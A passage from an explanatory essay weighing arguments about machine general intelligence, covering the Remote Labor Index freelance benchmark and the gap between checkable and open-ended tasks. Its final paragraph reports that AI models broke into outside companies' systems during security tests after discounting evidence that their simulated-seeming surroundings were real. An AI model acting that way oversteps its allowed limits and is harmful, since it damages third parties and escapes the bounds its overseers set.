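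This seems to answer the theorem completely. Yudkowsky's use of AlphaGo Zero is less convincing. Human players learn Go from teachers and centuries of recorded games. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, played only against itself, and in three days it was far better than any person. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between this and the problems that people solve, but there is at least one relevant difference. The rules of Go fit on a page, so the program could contain its whole environment and work out the exact result of any move. No one can simulate a drug trial or an economy that exactly.

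Chollet's argument is strongest against a machine that improves itself in isolation. The leading AI companies instead train their models on the written record of the civilization that he thinks makes people intelligent, and then connect them to the internet.

### What agents do at work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests how well such connected machines do freelance work. The researchers give AI agents real projects that clients had paid people to do, and count how often the agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. At the start, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

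In all this work, both the client's instructions and the finished product are digital files. The index therefore bears mainly on the body claim, and only for work that people do at a computer. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months although none of the agents acquired a body, so the lack of a body was not what had held them back on those projects. The index does not show how well a machine would do as a plumber or a laboratory technician.

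The result also counts somewhat against the interaction claim. If professional work depended on a process that no computation can reproduce, a computer should not match professionals on two projects in five. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that those were the routine projects. The failures, almost three in five, are harder to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, argues that even a very capable AI will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and that such failures alone don't show that it lacks general intelligence. The paper also argues that excellence at one kind of task doesn't show that an AI has broad abilities.

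In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan who wrote about grounding) described a related pattern. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They expect the speed of AI's effects on the world to depend more on changes in people and organizations than on gains in capability.

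The chasm bears on the knowledge claim. The environment gives quick, clear feedback on checkable tasks. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a developer can collect millions of such results and train a model on them. It may take ten years to see whether a research program was worth starting, and even then people will argue about it. On this reading, machines do depend on contact with an environment, in the form of feedback, and they improve fastest where feedback is easy to get. The freelance projects fall in between, because a person has to judge each result. The steep improvement on them suggests that slower and less clear feedback can also produce progress, even if the gap with mathematics is widening.

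Contact with an environment also doesn't help a thinker that disregards what it learns from it. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and they discounted evidence that the surroundings were real. People make the same kind of mistake when they hear that a fire alarm is a drill and ignore the smell of smoke. A research machine with this habit would give its instructions more weight than its data, and each round of Good's loop would waste experiments until developers trained the habit out.
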